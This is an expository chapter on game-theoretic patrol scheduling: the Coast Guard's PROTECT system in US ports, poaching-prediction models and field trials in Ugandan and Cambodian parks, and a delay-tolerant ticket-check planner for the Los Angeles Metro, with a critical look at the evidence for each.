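In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began using a program called PROTECT to schedule its security patrols in the port of Boston. As at the Los Angeles airport, there are too few crews to guard every site. ARMOR assumed a perfectly rational attacker, but PROTECT assumes a quantal response, largely because of BRQR's laboratory results. In *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) believe that this was the first real-world use of the quantal response model.

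### From targets to a schedule

Boston was the test site because of its simple geography and mix of infrastructure, according to Defense Media Network's 2012 article *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*. The designers first treated every target as a separate stop. This required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and seemed to micromanage the boat crews, so they grouped neighbouring targets into nine patrol areas.

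A patrol is a route that starts and ends at the base, passes through adjoining areas and fits within a time limit. In each area the crew can query, observe or pass through. Longer activities have a better chance of stopping an attack but leave time for fewer areas. A firm of risk analysts valued each target by the deaths, injuries and economic damage an attack could cause. The resulting payoffs ran from −10 to 5 for the defender and from −5 to 10 for the attacker.

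The number of possible routes grows very quickly with the time limit, so PROTECT merges routes that cover the same areas with the same activities in a different order. If a boat visits an area twice, only the more effective activity counts. PROTECT also drops any patrol if another covers the same areas with better activities. An and colleagues report that, with a limit of 90 minutes, these steps cut the memory needed from 540 to 20 megabytes, and that the program could not handle longer patrols without them.

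Let $a_j$ be the probability of choosing patrol $j$, and $A_{ij}$ the chance that this patrol stops an attack on target $i$. The target's overall protection is then

$$x_i = \sum_j a_j A_{ij}$$

If the defender gets $R_i$ when an attack on target $i$ fails and $P_i$ when it succeeds, the program looks for the patrol probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_i q_i(x)\,\bigl[x_i R_i + (1-x_i)P_i\bigr]$$

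where $q_i(x)$ is the probability that a quantal attacker chooses target $i$.

This is a hard problem, because each $q_i$ is a ratio of exponentials that changes with the whole plan. BRQR's repeated searches could still miss the best plan. PROTECT's algorithm, PASAQ, sets a trial payoff and checks whether any plan can reach it, which lets it multiply out the ratio. It then raises or lowers the trial payoff, halving the range left to search each time. For each check, it replaces the curves with short straight segments so that standard optimisation software can solve the problem. An and colleagues give an error bound that shrinks as the segments get shorter and the final range gets smaller.

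The result is a set of probabilities. To turn them into a schedule for the crews, PROTECT draws a patrol at random according to these probabilities, picks one of the equivalent routes with equal chances, and draws a starting hour. In one sample schedule, a boat leaves the base at 3 p.m. on the first day, goes out through areas 5, 6 and 8 to area 9, and returns the same way. The next day's patrol starts at 3 a.m.

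A truly random schedule can look faulty. One user noticed that no patrol in a 60-day test started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether the program was broken. When 60 starting times are drawn at random from 24 equally likely hours, each hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up, so about two hours will be missing on average.

### What was left to gain in a zero-sum game

The designers modelled Boston as a zero-sum game for simplicity. A more realistic game would have required separate estimates of what attackers value, and the Coast Guard planned to relax the assumption later. As in the zero-sum laboratory game, the best plan against a perfectly rational attacker was also the maximin plan, which an attacker's mistakes could not hurt. PROTECT therefore needed a model of mistakes only to exploit them, and exploiting them meant accepting a lower guaranteed payoff.

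To see the size of this trade, suppose one boat guards a ferry terminal and a pier. An attack on the terminal gives the attacker 10 if the boat is away and −5 if it is there, while an attack on the pier gives 2 or −1. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's. Under the maximin plan, the boat spends 61% of its time at the terminal and the rest at the pier. Attacking either target then gives the attacker 0.83 on average, so the defender gets −0.83 whichever target the attacker chooses.

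A quantal attacker facing this plan picks each target half the time. Moving one percentage point of the boat's time to the terminal makes an attack there worth 0.15 less and an attack on the pier worth 0.03 more. The defender gains on average, so the quantal plan shifts protection from the low-stakes pier to the high-stakes terminal. The table gives the defender's expected payoff.

| Boat's time at the terminal | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 4 | Perfect attacker |
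|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (maximin) | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| 64% (best for λ = 1.5) | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.85 | −0.91 |
| 69% (best for λ = 0.5) | −0.60 | −0.93 | −1.07 | −1.08 |

The plan for λ = 1.5 gains about 0.08 if the estimate is right and loses about 0.08 against a perfect attacker. It beats maximin as long as the attacker's true λ is below about 3.3. The plan for λ = 0.5 can gain or lose more, and it does worse than maximin even against an attacker with λ = 1.5.

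The last column is also each plan's worst case against any attacker, including one who doesn't follow the quantal model. A defender can calculate this figure in advance from its own payoffs, without knowing what the attacker wants. PROTECT's risk was therefore limited and measurable, although An and colleagues do not report the worst case for the Boston plan. Milec and colleagues measured the same risk in randomly generated zero-sum games. A perfect opponent could not exploit equilibrium play but could exploit every strategy tuned to a quantal opponent, one of them far less than the others.

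A quantal plan shifts protection away from low-stakes targets, which is a concern because players in the laboratory games chose lightly guarded gates more often than quantal response predicts. If real attackers share that preference, they will choose those low-stakes targets more often than the model predicts.

### Choosing λ without any attacks

Yang and colleagues had estimated λ for BRQR from the choices of people who played the game. Boston had no record of attacks to learn from, so the designers set λ using the payoffs and the advice of Coast Guard specialists in terrorist behaviour.

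The designers first ruled out the extreme values of λ, 0 (random choice) and infinity (perfect choice). With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random, while one with λ = 4 concentrated on a single target. The specialists recommended a broad range, and the designers settled on 0.5 to 4. This range covers the values over which the model's predicted choices change from nearly random to nearly perfect, so it provides little information about actual terrorists.

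The designers then computed the best plan for each of several values of λ in the range, and calculated each plan's payoff against attackers with every other value. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the highest average payoff when all values in the range were equally likely. In symbols, they chose the μ that maximises the average of $U(\mu,\lambda)$ over λ from 0.5 to 4, where $U(\mu,\lambda)$ is the defender's payoff from the plan for μ against an attacker with λ.

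A λ of 1.5 produces the plan that does best on average when the planner doesn't know how carefully terrorists choose, so it isn't an estimate of how carefully they do. It assumes a more careful attacker than the people in the experiments. The students' λ of 0.76 applied to payoffs with a range of 20 points, which corresponds to about 1 on Boston's 15-point range. The Israeli intelligence experts' 0.91 corresponds to about 1.2.

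This is a sensible way to plan for an unknown follower, and it needs only payoffs and a range. But the answer depends heavily on the range. In the example with the terminal and the pier, the procedure gives a λ of about 2.1, whereas it would give about 3.9 if the range ran from 0.5 to 8. Nobody had data showing that 4 was a better upper limit than 8, and weighting every value equally is also a guess. An and colleagues call the choice of λ a complex issue and leave it for future work.

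An average can also hide a poor result at one end of the range. A more cautious defender could choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the range. That wouldn't help if the attacker isn't a quantal responder, because the attackers in the range all follow the quantal response formula and differ only in the amount of noise. Limiting how far the guaranteed payoff may fall would still help, since the guarantee holds against any attacker.

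A developer could use the same procedure before releasing an assistant, when there are no data on how people will respond to it. The Coast Guard's best plan against a perfect attacker was also safe against an imperfect one, but a developer whose users are partners would not have that advantage.

### Simulated attackers and missed patrols

The designers tested the Boston plan on simulated attackers with λ from 0 to 6. The plan designed for λ = 1.5 beat the plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker at every attacker λ from 0.5 to 4. Two cruder plans, one that spread protection evenly and one designed for random attacks, did well against a random attacker but got worse quickly as λ rose.

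Most of this follows from how the simulation was set up. The designers had picked 1.5 because it did well on average over that range, and the simulated attackers chose targets by the formula behind the plan. The simulation does show that a single plan could beat maximin across the whole range. This was not guaranteed, because in the two-target example the plan for λ = 1.5 falls behind maximin before λ reaches 4. The simulation provides no evidence about attackers who choose in some other way, as people usually did in the MATCH experiment.

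The test of execution error is more informative. Coast Guard crews have many duties, and an emergency can pull a boat off its patrol. To simulate this, the designers changed each target's protection by a random amount of up to 0.1 in one test and up to 0.2 in another, and averaged the results over 200 samples. Both plans did worse, but the quantal plan now outperformed the other at every λ tested, from 0 to 6, and its lead grew with the size of the error.

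An and colleagues attribute this to ties in the rational plan. That plan makes the defender's worst outcome as good as possible, which leaves several targets tied for worst. When errors change how well these targets are protected, at least one probably ends up with less protection than planned. The quantal plan usually has a single worst target, and errors are as likely to increase its protection as to reduce it.

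If five targets are tied and each one's protection can be off by up to 0.2 in either direction, the weakest of them will on average be 0.13 below plan. If a successful attack on that target is 15 points worse for the defender than a failed one, an attacker who finds it lowers the defender's expected payoff by about two points. Maximin protects the defender against anything the attacker might do, but not against the defender's own errors in carrying out the plan.

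The simulated attacker found the weak spots because it responded to the targets' actual protection, errors included. This is a fair model of a lasting problem, such as a crew that regularly skips the far end of the harbour, because anyone who watches long enough could notice it. It overstates the risk from a single missed visit, which no attacker could foresee.

The designers also tested attackers who misjudged the patrols or had different payoffs from those in the plan. Shieh, An and colleagues report in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* that the quantal plan did better when attackers misjudged each target's protection by up to 0.2, while the rational plan did the same or slightly worse. Noise in the attacker's payoffs helped both plans, as an attacker's mistakes generally do in a zero-sum game. The test left the defender's payoffs unchanged, so it can't show what would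 happen if the risk analysts had undervalued a target.

### What changed in the harbour

The Coast Guard evaluated PROTECT itself in Boston and allowed the designers to publish parts of the evaluation. The clearest evidence is a count of visits to each patrol area by day of the week. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day and dropped sharply on another, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. Under PROTECT, the weekly low disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits all week.

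Defense Media Network adds that the station exceeded its required number of visits with no extra crews or boat hours, and that it returned more often to the sites with the highest assessed risk. The station's staff found the schedule easy to use, partly because a 60-day plan helped them arrange rest, training and boat maintenance.

This is good evidence that the crews followed the schedule and that the old habits had gone. But drawing patrols at random should remove a weekly pattern even if the program assumes a perfectly rational attacker. The maximin plan would also have favoured the valuable areas. The counts therefore support randomised scheduling, but they don't show that quantal response improved it.

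A second piece of evidence is the assessment of a team that the Coast Guard had set up to think like attackers with ties to al-Qaeda. The team assessed the port before and after the change and concluded that the patrols had become a better deterrent. An and colleagues give no scores and do not describe how the team reached its judgement. The team was also not neutral, because its advice had helped persuade the designers to replace the rational attacker with a quantal one, and it had written new guidance for the boat crews on how to patrol.

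That guidance makes the third piece of evidence hard to interpret. The Coast Guard had no documented reports of illicit activity in the port before PROTECT, and afterwards its crews reported some. Businesses in the port commented that the Coast Guard seemed to be "everywhere, all the time". The designers count the reports as evidence for the program, since the number of boats hadn't changed. But the crews got new schedules and instructions, redrawn patrol areas and a wider set of activities at about the same time. They may have reported more because they were in better places, looked more carefully, or wrote down what they had previously ignored. An increase in crime could also explain the reports.

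There was no comparison port that kept its old schedules. No attack took place under either system, but this is weak evidence of deterrence because attacks on ports are rare anyway. A fairer test could have kept the new guidance in place throughout and alternated PROTECT's schedules with those of a simpler random planner. That test would still have measured patrol quality and detection of ordinary offences rather than the behaviour of terrorists, whose λ nobody has observed.

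### New York and later

The Coast Guard judged the Boston trial a success. In February 2012 the researchers turned to New York, which Shieh and colleagues describe as a much larger and more complicated port. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) lists New York as a site for development and testing. The Coast Guard also planned tests at Los Angeles and Long Beach before releasing the program to the whole service, which oversees 361 ports.

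The Los Angeles and Long Beach deployment began on 1 February 2013, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013). The national release was still only hoped for. Three months later, Johnson (2013) described a day with crews guarding the Staten Island Ferry, whose largest boats carry up to 4,500 people, in *How The US Coast Guard Uses Game Theory To Protect New York*.

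Protecting ferries required a different model, because ferries and their escorts move and an attacker can strike anywhere along the route. Perrault, Fang and colleagues write in *AI for Social Impact* (2020) that the Coast Guard used this model in New York, Boston and Houston. Milind Tambe, who led the research, told Route Fifty (*Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security*, 2016) that PROTECT was in use in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, and that the Coast Guard was considering more ports.

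There is little public record after that. Perrault and colleagues, who include Tambe, wrote in 2020 that the air marshals were still using their scheduling program, but did not say whether the Coast Guard was still using PROTECT. Their evidence for PROTECT is still that patrols became less predictable and that crews reported more illicit activity. Tambe had told Route Fifty that the port and airport projects sorely lacked historical data, whereas there was plenty on poachers.

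## Models of poachers learned from patrol data

Attacks on ports are rare, but poachers set wire snares all year round. Wildlife parks therefore accumulate records of where rangers patrolled and where they found snares, which researchers can use to fit a model of the follower, here the poacher, to real behaviour. The best-known result is the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which Perrault and colleagues describe as a model that predicts poaching, combined with programs that plan patrols. Its first version, in 2014, used SUQR, the laboratory model that scores each target by a weighted sum of its features.

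Poachers also differ from the players in most of the earlier experiments because they come back and can change their habits after a good or bad trip. Patrol records have large gaps. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) explains that rangers record a snare only if they patrol the right area at the right time and spot it, and that no victim reports the crime. An empty entry may mean that nobody set a snare or that the rangers missed it. This detection bias affects every model below that learns from park records.

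### Players who come back

Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, tested what happens when a planner keeps refitting its model to the same people. Online players hunted hippos in a simulated park of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger at any time. They could look up each cell's reward, its penalty and the chance of meeting a ranger there. The same players returned for five rounds over about two weeks, and an average of 38 completed all five for each model and layout of animals. The first round always used the maximin plan because there were no data yet. After each round, the researchers refitted the model and used the resulting plan in the next one.

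SUQR failed at the first refit because its weight on guarding came out positive, as if rangers attracted poachers, even though the players had avoided the most heavily guarded cells. Kar and colleagues proved that with a positive weight the model's best plan has no randomness, so some cells never have a ranger. They attributed the positive weight to the way people perceive probabilities, and replaced the guarding probability x with a fitted curve f(x). According to the curve, players treated low and middling risks as smaller than they were and high risks as larger, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts. The maximin plan may also have contributed. It sends more rangers where there are more animals, so danger and reward rose together in the first round's data, making their effects hard to separate.

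The researchers' new model, SHARP, adds the effect of past results. Among players whose attack had succeeded, 75% chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. Some of this gap may not be learning, because a player who always prefers lightly guarded cells will succeed more often and stay with them anyway. SHARP gives each kind of cell an attractiveness A, the average over past rounds of

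$$\frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures}}$$

and uses it to adjust the weights:

$$\hat U = (1-dA)\,[w_1 f(x) + w_4 D] + (1+dA)\,[w_2 \phi + w_3 P]$$

Here φ is the number of animals, P the penalty and D the distance from the player's starting point. After successes, the model gives less weight to guards and distance and more to animals. The factor d rises from 1/4 after the first round to 1 after the fourth, so the model relies less on past results while there are few of them. In one of the researchers' examples, a perfect record in the first round raises a cell's utility from −0.29 to 0.855, which roughly triples the odds of choosing it over a cell whose utility hasn't changed.

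In the second round, every learned model except SHARP did significantly worse than repeating the maximin plan. On one layout, the defender averaged −0.10 with SHARP, −0.18 with maximin and −5.26 with SUQR, even though SUQR included the probability correction. On another, SUQR needed all five rounds to make up its early loss. A version of SUQR that fits separate weights to each attack, which the researchers had used as the basis for PAWS, did worst throughout.

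Kar and colleagues attribute the early losses to the narrow range of the data. The maximin plan had shown players only a few levels of guarding, so the models had to extrapolate how people would respond to other levels, and more players in the first round would not have helped. In a real park, a round can last for months. Poachers could kill many animals during a bad second round, and the rangers might stop trusting the software.

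### Snares that rangers miss

In an online game the researchers see every attack. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, built a model for parks, where they don't. It splits the chance of finding snares in a cell into three parts:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{rangers present}) \times P(\text{rangers notice})$$

The chance that poachers attack a cell depends on its terrain, animals, and distance to roads, rivers and villages, how often rangers patrol it, and whether poachers attacked it in the previous period. Because nobody observes the attacks directly, the fitting procedure estimates where they happened, adjusts the model's weights to fit that estimate, and repeats both steps until the results converge.

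Nguyen and colleagues used 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda and divided the park into more than 2,500 cells of one square kilometre. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random cell with recorded poaching above a random cell without it, so guessing at random scores 0.5. For poaching of commercial animals such as elephants and hippos, CAPTURE scored 0.75. SUQR, which had predicted laboratory players better than competing models, scored 0.575, only slightly better than chance.

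A model can predict what rangers will find and still be wrong about where poachers go. Suppose rangers find snares on 10% of their visits to a cell. Snares may be there on 20% of visits and rangers find them half the time, or they may be there on 50% of visits and rangers find them a fifth of the time. Single visits can't distinguish these cases. Pairs of visits could if the snares stayed in place, since rangers would find them on both visits 5% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. But rangers remove the snares they find, so the two visits can't be compared this way.

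The weight on patrols matters most to a planner because it measures how poachers respond to the leader. For one type of poaching and one season, CAPTURE's estimate was −0.7 for 2011, −1.78 for 2013 and −17.39 for 2014. Nguyen and colleagues read the negative weights as the first real-world evidence that patrols affect poachers, and the changes as a sign that the effect varies over time. But a tenfold jump in one year is hard to believe, because consecutive fits share three of their four years of training data. There may have been too little data to estimate the weight reliably.

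### Decision trees in place of preferences

*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) set out to forecast attacks and found that CAPTURE estimated them poorly. In some cases CAPTURE predicted an almost certain attack in 80% of the cells. It was fitted to predict what rangers found, so its detection component could mask bad estimates of the attacks themselves. The researchers tried a simpler detection model, patrol data from the previous period, and a penalty on cells that are hard to reach, but none of these worked well.

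Their own system, INTERCEPT, uses five decision trees rather than a formula for what poachers want. Each tree sorts cells through a series of questions about features such as terrain, roads and animals, and the system flags a cell if most of the trees vote to flag it. Two of the trees also use whether the cell is near a predicted hot spot. Two others count a false alarm as less than a full error, because the rangers may have missed a snare there.

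The table compares the models on records not used to train them. Precision is the share of flagged cells that had recorded poaching, and recall is the share of cells with recorded poaching that the model flagged.

| Model | 2014 precision | 2014 recall | 2015 precision | 2015 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every cell | 3% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 13% | 63% |
| CAPTURE using only earlier patrols | 8% | 48% | 11% | 57% |
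| INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 63% | 41% |

Kar and colleagues consider the version of CAPTURE with earlier patrols the realistic one for forecasting, and it was barely more precise than flagging every cell. They counted a cell as flagged if CAPTURE gave it an above-average chance of attack, a crude cutoff that tends to produce false alarms. But INTERCEPT also predicted what rangers would find better on a score that covers all cutoffs, by 0.45 to 0.33 in 2014 and 0.49 to 0.29 in 2015.

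The study compared 193 variants of 41 models on the same two years, so some of the winner's margin is probably luck. Simplicity alone doesn't explain the result, since a single ordinary tree did worse than CAPTURE in 2014 on a score that combines precision and recall, and logistic regression flagged no cells. The trees were also more practical. CAPTURE took hours to fit on a computing cluster, which rangers in Uganda don't have, while wildlife experts could check the trees' five sets of rules by hand.

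Later versions of PAWS combined more models and handled missed snares differently. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes one called iWare-E. A snare proves that a poacher was there, however briefly the rangers searched, but an empty record means little if they walked only a few hundred metres. iWare-E therefore trains 10 or 20 models on different selections of the data. Each selection keeps every find and drops the empty records from cells where patrol effort fell below some threshold. This raised the ranking score by an average of 0.10 over the same kinds of model trained in the ordinary way.

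Xu and colleagues also used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and had the patrol planner give a lower score to cells with uncertain predictions. They report that this increases snare detection by 30% on average, but the 30% is a gain in the adjusted score, which the new plan maximises by design, and not a count of snares. Lowering the scores of uncertain cells also keeps rangers away from the places they know least about, so the gaps in the data remain. Xu and colleagues point out that a park could use the same uncertainty estimates to send patrols to those places.

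### What the field tests measured

The field tests provide good evidence that a model like this can predict where snares are, weak evidence that it helps patrols find more of them, and no evidence that it reduces poaching.

In the first test, Kar, Ford and colleagues sent rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park to two areas of about nine square kilometres each for a month. The rangers found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, an active wire snare and a cache of ten antelope snares. This was about ten times the monthly average in and around those areas since 2003. But the rangers had rarely patrolled these areas before, so a month of patrols might have found snares whatever the model had predicted. Xu and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there was no control group.

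Later tests compared areas that the model rated differently. Perrault and colleagues describe an eight-month test in the same park that covered 27 areas, each rated high or low threat. Gholami and Ford report that rangers found more snares and snared animals where the model predicted more poaching.

Xu and colleagues then ran tests in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They used areas of 2 by 2 kilometres in Murchison Falls and 15 blocks of 3 by 3 kilometres in Srepok, all with little past patrolling, and did not tell the rangers which areas the model had predicted to be risky. The table gives the number of one-kilometre cells where rangers found signs of poaching, out of those they patrolled.

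| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None found |

The results from Srepok are more convincing than those from Murchison Falls. In the first Srepok trial, rangers covered 104 kilometres in the high-risk blocks, 111 in the medium-risk ones and 84 in the low-risk ones, so differences in effort can't explain the pattern. In Murchison Falls, rangers covered about 5 kilometres per cell in high-risk areas and 2.5 in low-risk ones. For every 100 kilometres, they found poaching in about 9 cells in high-risk areas, 10 in medium-risk areas and 5 in low-risk areas. These rates somewhat understate the model's performance, since searching further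 in a cell where poaching has already been found can't add to the count. But they suggest that much of the gap in finds between high-risk and medium-risk areas came from the extra searching.

The main evidence that patrols find more snares comes from Srepok, where rangers removed over 1,000 snares in the first month of the test. They told the researchers that they usually removed 200 or 300. However, the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, and the test took place in the dry season, when rangers can cross the rivers. Snares may also have built up over a long time in places that rangers had seldom visited.

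It is also unclear how many of the snares came from the test blocks. The rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but Xu and colleagues count only 19 such cells in the blocks over the whole two-month trial, so at least 13 of the 32 must have been outside the blocks. A fair test would give some teams the model's suggestions and others the usual plans, for the same number of days in similar areas.

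None of these tests measured whether poaching fell. A drop in the number of snares found isn't enough to show that it did, because poachers might have hidden their snares better or moved elsewhere rather than given up. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which heavier patrolling reduced poaching in one cell but pushed some of it into neighbouring ones.

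The planner that Xu and colleagues describe doesn't aim at deterrence either. It gives the rangers a point for each attack they detect and nothing for one they prevent, so a patrol that scared every poacher away would score zero. Detection is still a sensible goal if poachers will set snares anyway, because removing the snares saves animals.

### When the patrols change

A planner fits a model to data from past patrols and then uses it to design new patrols, to which poachers may respond differently. Suppose rangers have spent 60% of their time in a northern valley and 20% in a southern one, and poachers have split evenly between the two. In one SUQR-type model that fits these data, poachers ignore rangers and like both valleys equally. In another, guarding has a weight of −5 and the north has an extra appeal of 2, which exactly offsets the heavier guarding there.

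If the rangers now spend 40% of their time in each valley, the first model still predicts an even split, while the second predicts that 88% of the poachers will go north. The planner can't find out which model is right by collecting more data from the old patrols. Real records have a further problem. Rangers tend to go where they expect poachers, so patrols and poaching can rise together even if patrols deter poachers. A developer faces the same difficulty when fitting a model of users to the logs of one version of an assistant and using that model to design the next version.

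Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2016), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, explain why models that predicted attacks well had sometimes led to poor plans in earlier research on security games. An accuracy test averages over the strategies in the data, so a model can pass it and still be badly wrong about attacks under the new strategy that the planner picks.

Their guarantee for the defender's payoff therefore requires, beyond accuracy, that the data include both strategies close to the true best plan and strategies close to the plan the model recommends. Nobody knows the best plan in advance, so they advise collecting responses to many different strategies rather than many responses to a few.

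### How many responses are enough

Sinha and colleagues also worked out how much data a model needs. They require the fitted model's average prediction error to come within α of the best possible for that type of model, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose each of T targets has its own fixed appeal and all of them share one weight on guarding, as in the example with the valleys. The number of observed attacks that suffices is then at most of the order of

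$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + T\log\frac{T}{\alpha}\right)$$

The amount of data required grows slightly faster than the number of targets, and halving the error takes a little more than four times the data. In standard SUQR, a few shared weights on known features determine every target's appeal, so the term T log(T/α) shrinks to log(T/α). If the planner assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly with the patrols, the term becomes $T^{T+1}/\alpha^T$, which is far too large to be practical for more than a handful of targets.

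These formulas are upper limits, so a model can do better on real data than its formula guarantees. On a year of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park, with 655 attacks, the smooth model predicted better than SUQR despite its far worse guarantee. Sinha and colleagues estimated that two more years of records would lower SUQR's error only from 1.8 to 1.64 on their scale.

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, in *Three Strategies to Success*, proved a stronger result for a follower who obeys quantal response. If the leader sees enough responses to just three sufficiently different strategies, it can predict the response to any other strategy and find a nearly optimal plan. Each target t has a utility $w_t p_t + c_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the defender guards it, and both $w_t$ and $c_t$ are unknown. Only differences in utility matter, so the last target, n, can have $c_n = 0$.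 The ratio of attacks on t to attacks on n then gives

$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{P(n)} = w_t p_t + c_t - w_n p_n$$

With n targets, the leader has 2n − 1 unknowns to find, and each strategy supplies n − 1 equations. Two strategies leave the leader one equation short, and three are enough. The valley example assumed that both valleys share the same weight on guarding, which removes one unknown, so two strategies would be enough in that case.

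The three strategies must be clearly different. Halving all the differences between them increases the number of responses the theorem requires 64-fold. In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, about 2,000 attacks against each of three well-separated strategies reduced the error in the predicted attack probabilities to about two percentage points. Haghtalab and colleagues also used data from the earlier experiments with people, where each game had five strategies to choose from. Models fitted to the three most different strategies predicted better than models fitted to the three most similar ones in 26 of 30 games.

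Most of the theorem's assumptions fail in parks. The theorem requires that poachers don't adapt to past results, but SHARP's players seemed to. It also requires that the leader knows its own mixed strategy, but park records contain only the routes that rangers took. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating all the patrols of one season as draws from a single strategy. The calculation also assumes that every attack is seen and is independent of the others, but rangers miss snares, and one poacher may set dozens on a single trip.

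These objections weaken the numbers more than the practical advice. A park that deliberately tries a few distinct patrol policies, each for long enough that poachers notice, will learn more about their responses than one that repeats the same policy for years. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this idea in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, with 23 possible patrol schedules and 23 targets. In one version, the defender adapts its patrols as it learns what the poachers value. The simulated poachers follow quantal response exactly, so the simulation can't test whether the method would work on poachers who don't.

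### Newer models and planned trials

In 2019, Xu and colleagues expected that within a year PAWS would become part of SMART, the software that rangers at more than 800 protected areas use to log their patrols. In August 2025, Kong and colleagues described those earlier models as deployed through SMART, but the newest models have been tested only on past or artificial data.

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI model behind many image generators, to predict how many snares poachers will set in each cell. The model's squared error on real poaching data was 23.46, compared with 24.40 for plain linear regression. The paper's planning method may be more useful than its predictive model. It assumes that the true behaviour lies within a set distance of the prediction, and chooses the patrols with the best worst-case result.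 This combines a learned model with robust optimisation, as the improved version of MATCH did in the laboratory. The planner still has to choose the distance, and one that suits the old patrols may be too small for very different ones.

Kong and colleagues' own model, WILDFLOW, starts from a simple statistical forecast, refines it with a related generative method, and models detection separately. They tested it on past records from high-risk areas of the two Ugandan parks, using a score that summarises precision across all levels of recall. In Murchison Falls, WILDFLOW averaged 0.411, against 0.384 for the next best model. In Queen Elizabeth, it averaged 0.205, against 0.186 for the next best, logistic regression, which also beat most of the neural networks in Murchison Falls. Some parks have 20 years of records, but Kong and colleagues train on at most the last three because changes in staffing,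 prices and land use make older data a poor guide.

Kong and colleagues plan field trials in Murchison Falls and in Cross River National Park in Nigeria. As in the earlier Murchison Falls test, rangers won't know the risk ratings. This time, the researchers intend to keep patrol effort similar in high-, medium- and low-risk areas and count the snares found per kilometre. That would remove the earlier test's main weakness, but the trials won't measure whether poaching falls.

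## Officers who carry out computer-made patrol plans

Police officers, boat crews and rangers carry out the schedules that all of these patrol programs produce, and in the game they count as part of the leader. In early models, they followed the schedule exactly. But the follower responds to the patrols that actually take place, which may differ from the planned ones. PROTECT's designers simulated this execution error as random changes in each target's protection. They did not address how a crew should continue a patrol after something goes wrong.

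That question became pressing on the Los Angeles Metro, which has about 300,000 riders a day and no ticket gates. Officers from the county sheriff's department check tickets in stations and on trains, and a program called TRUSTS plans the checks. In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012) kept the patrols simple so that officers could carry them out more easily.

### What a delay does to a timed schedule

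A TRUSTS schedule is a list of ticket checks, each with a place and a time. Suppose it tells a team to check a station until 9:10 and then board the 9:12 train. If the team is still writing a citation at 9:12, it misses the train and can't reach its later checks on time.

*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports that events such as citations, arrests and emergencies interrupted four of the first five trials, and that officers often abandoned the rest of the schedule. Earlier researchers had designed plans that could tolerate a small share of mistakes, but those plans had no instructions for a team that had missed its train.

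### Instructions for every place and time

Delle Fave and colleagues rebuilt the planner as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose results are partly random. Each state is a place and a time, such as a certain station at 9:24. In each state the team can either stay to check tickets or board a train, and every action has some chance of a delay.

Let w(s, a) be the probability that a team reaches state s and takes action a there, and T(s, a, s′) the chance that this action leads to state s′. The probability of that whole step is

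$$x(s,a,s') = w(s,a)\,T(s,a,s')$$

For each state, the total probability of the steps leading into it must equal the total probability of the actions taken there. These constraints are linear, so standard software can find the best plan, including how to respond to delays, without listing every possible patrol.

The planner assumes that riders know their chance D of being checked for a ticket. A ticket costs $1.50 and the model sets the fine at $100, so a rider buys a ticket only if D is at least 1.5%. The expected revenue from one rider is the smaller of $1.50 and $100 × D, and the planner maximises the total over all riders.

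The solution gives the team a rule for each state:

$$\text{probability of action } a \text{ in state } s = \frac{w(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} w(s,a')}$$

Suppose the plan puts a team at a certain station at 9:24 on 5% of days. The team boards a northbound train on 3% of days and stays at the station on the other 2%. Any team there at 9:24 should therefore board with probability 60% (3 out of 5), whether it arrived on schedule or after a delay.

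Officers don't have to make these random choices themselves. The designers draw schedules from the rules in advance and load them onto a phone app, which shows the next checks. After a delay, an officer enters the team's location and the app shows a new list that starts from there.

Delle Fave and colleagues compared this method with two simple ways of continuing an interrupted schedule. They simulated six teams patrolling the Metro's Red Line for three hours, with ten-minute delays.

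| What a team does after a delay | Revenue lost as the chance of delay rises from 0 to 25% | Riders who evade at a 5% chance of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Goes back to base | 75% | 74% |
| Picks its next actions at random | 37% | 44% |
| Follows the new planner's rules | Under 5% | Barely more than with no delays |

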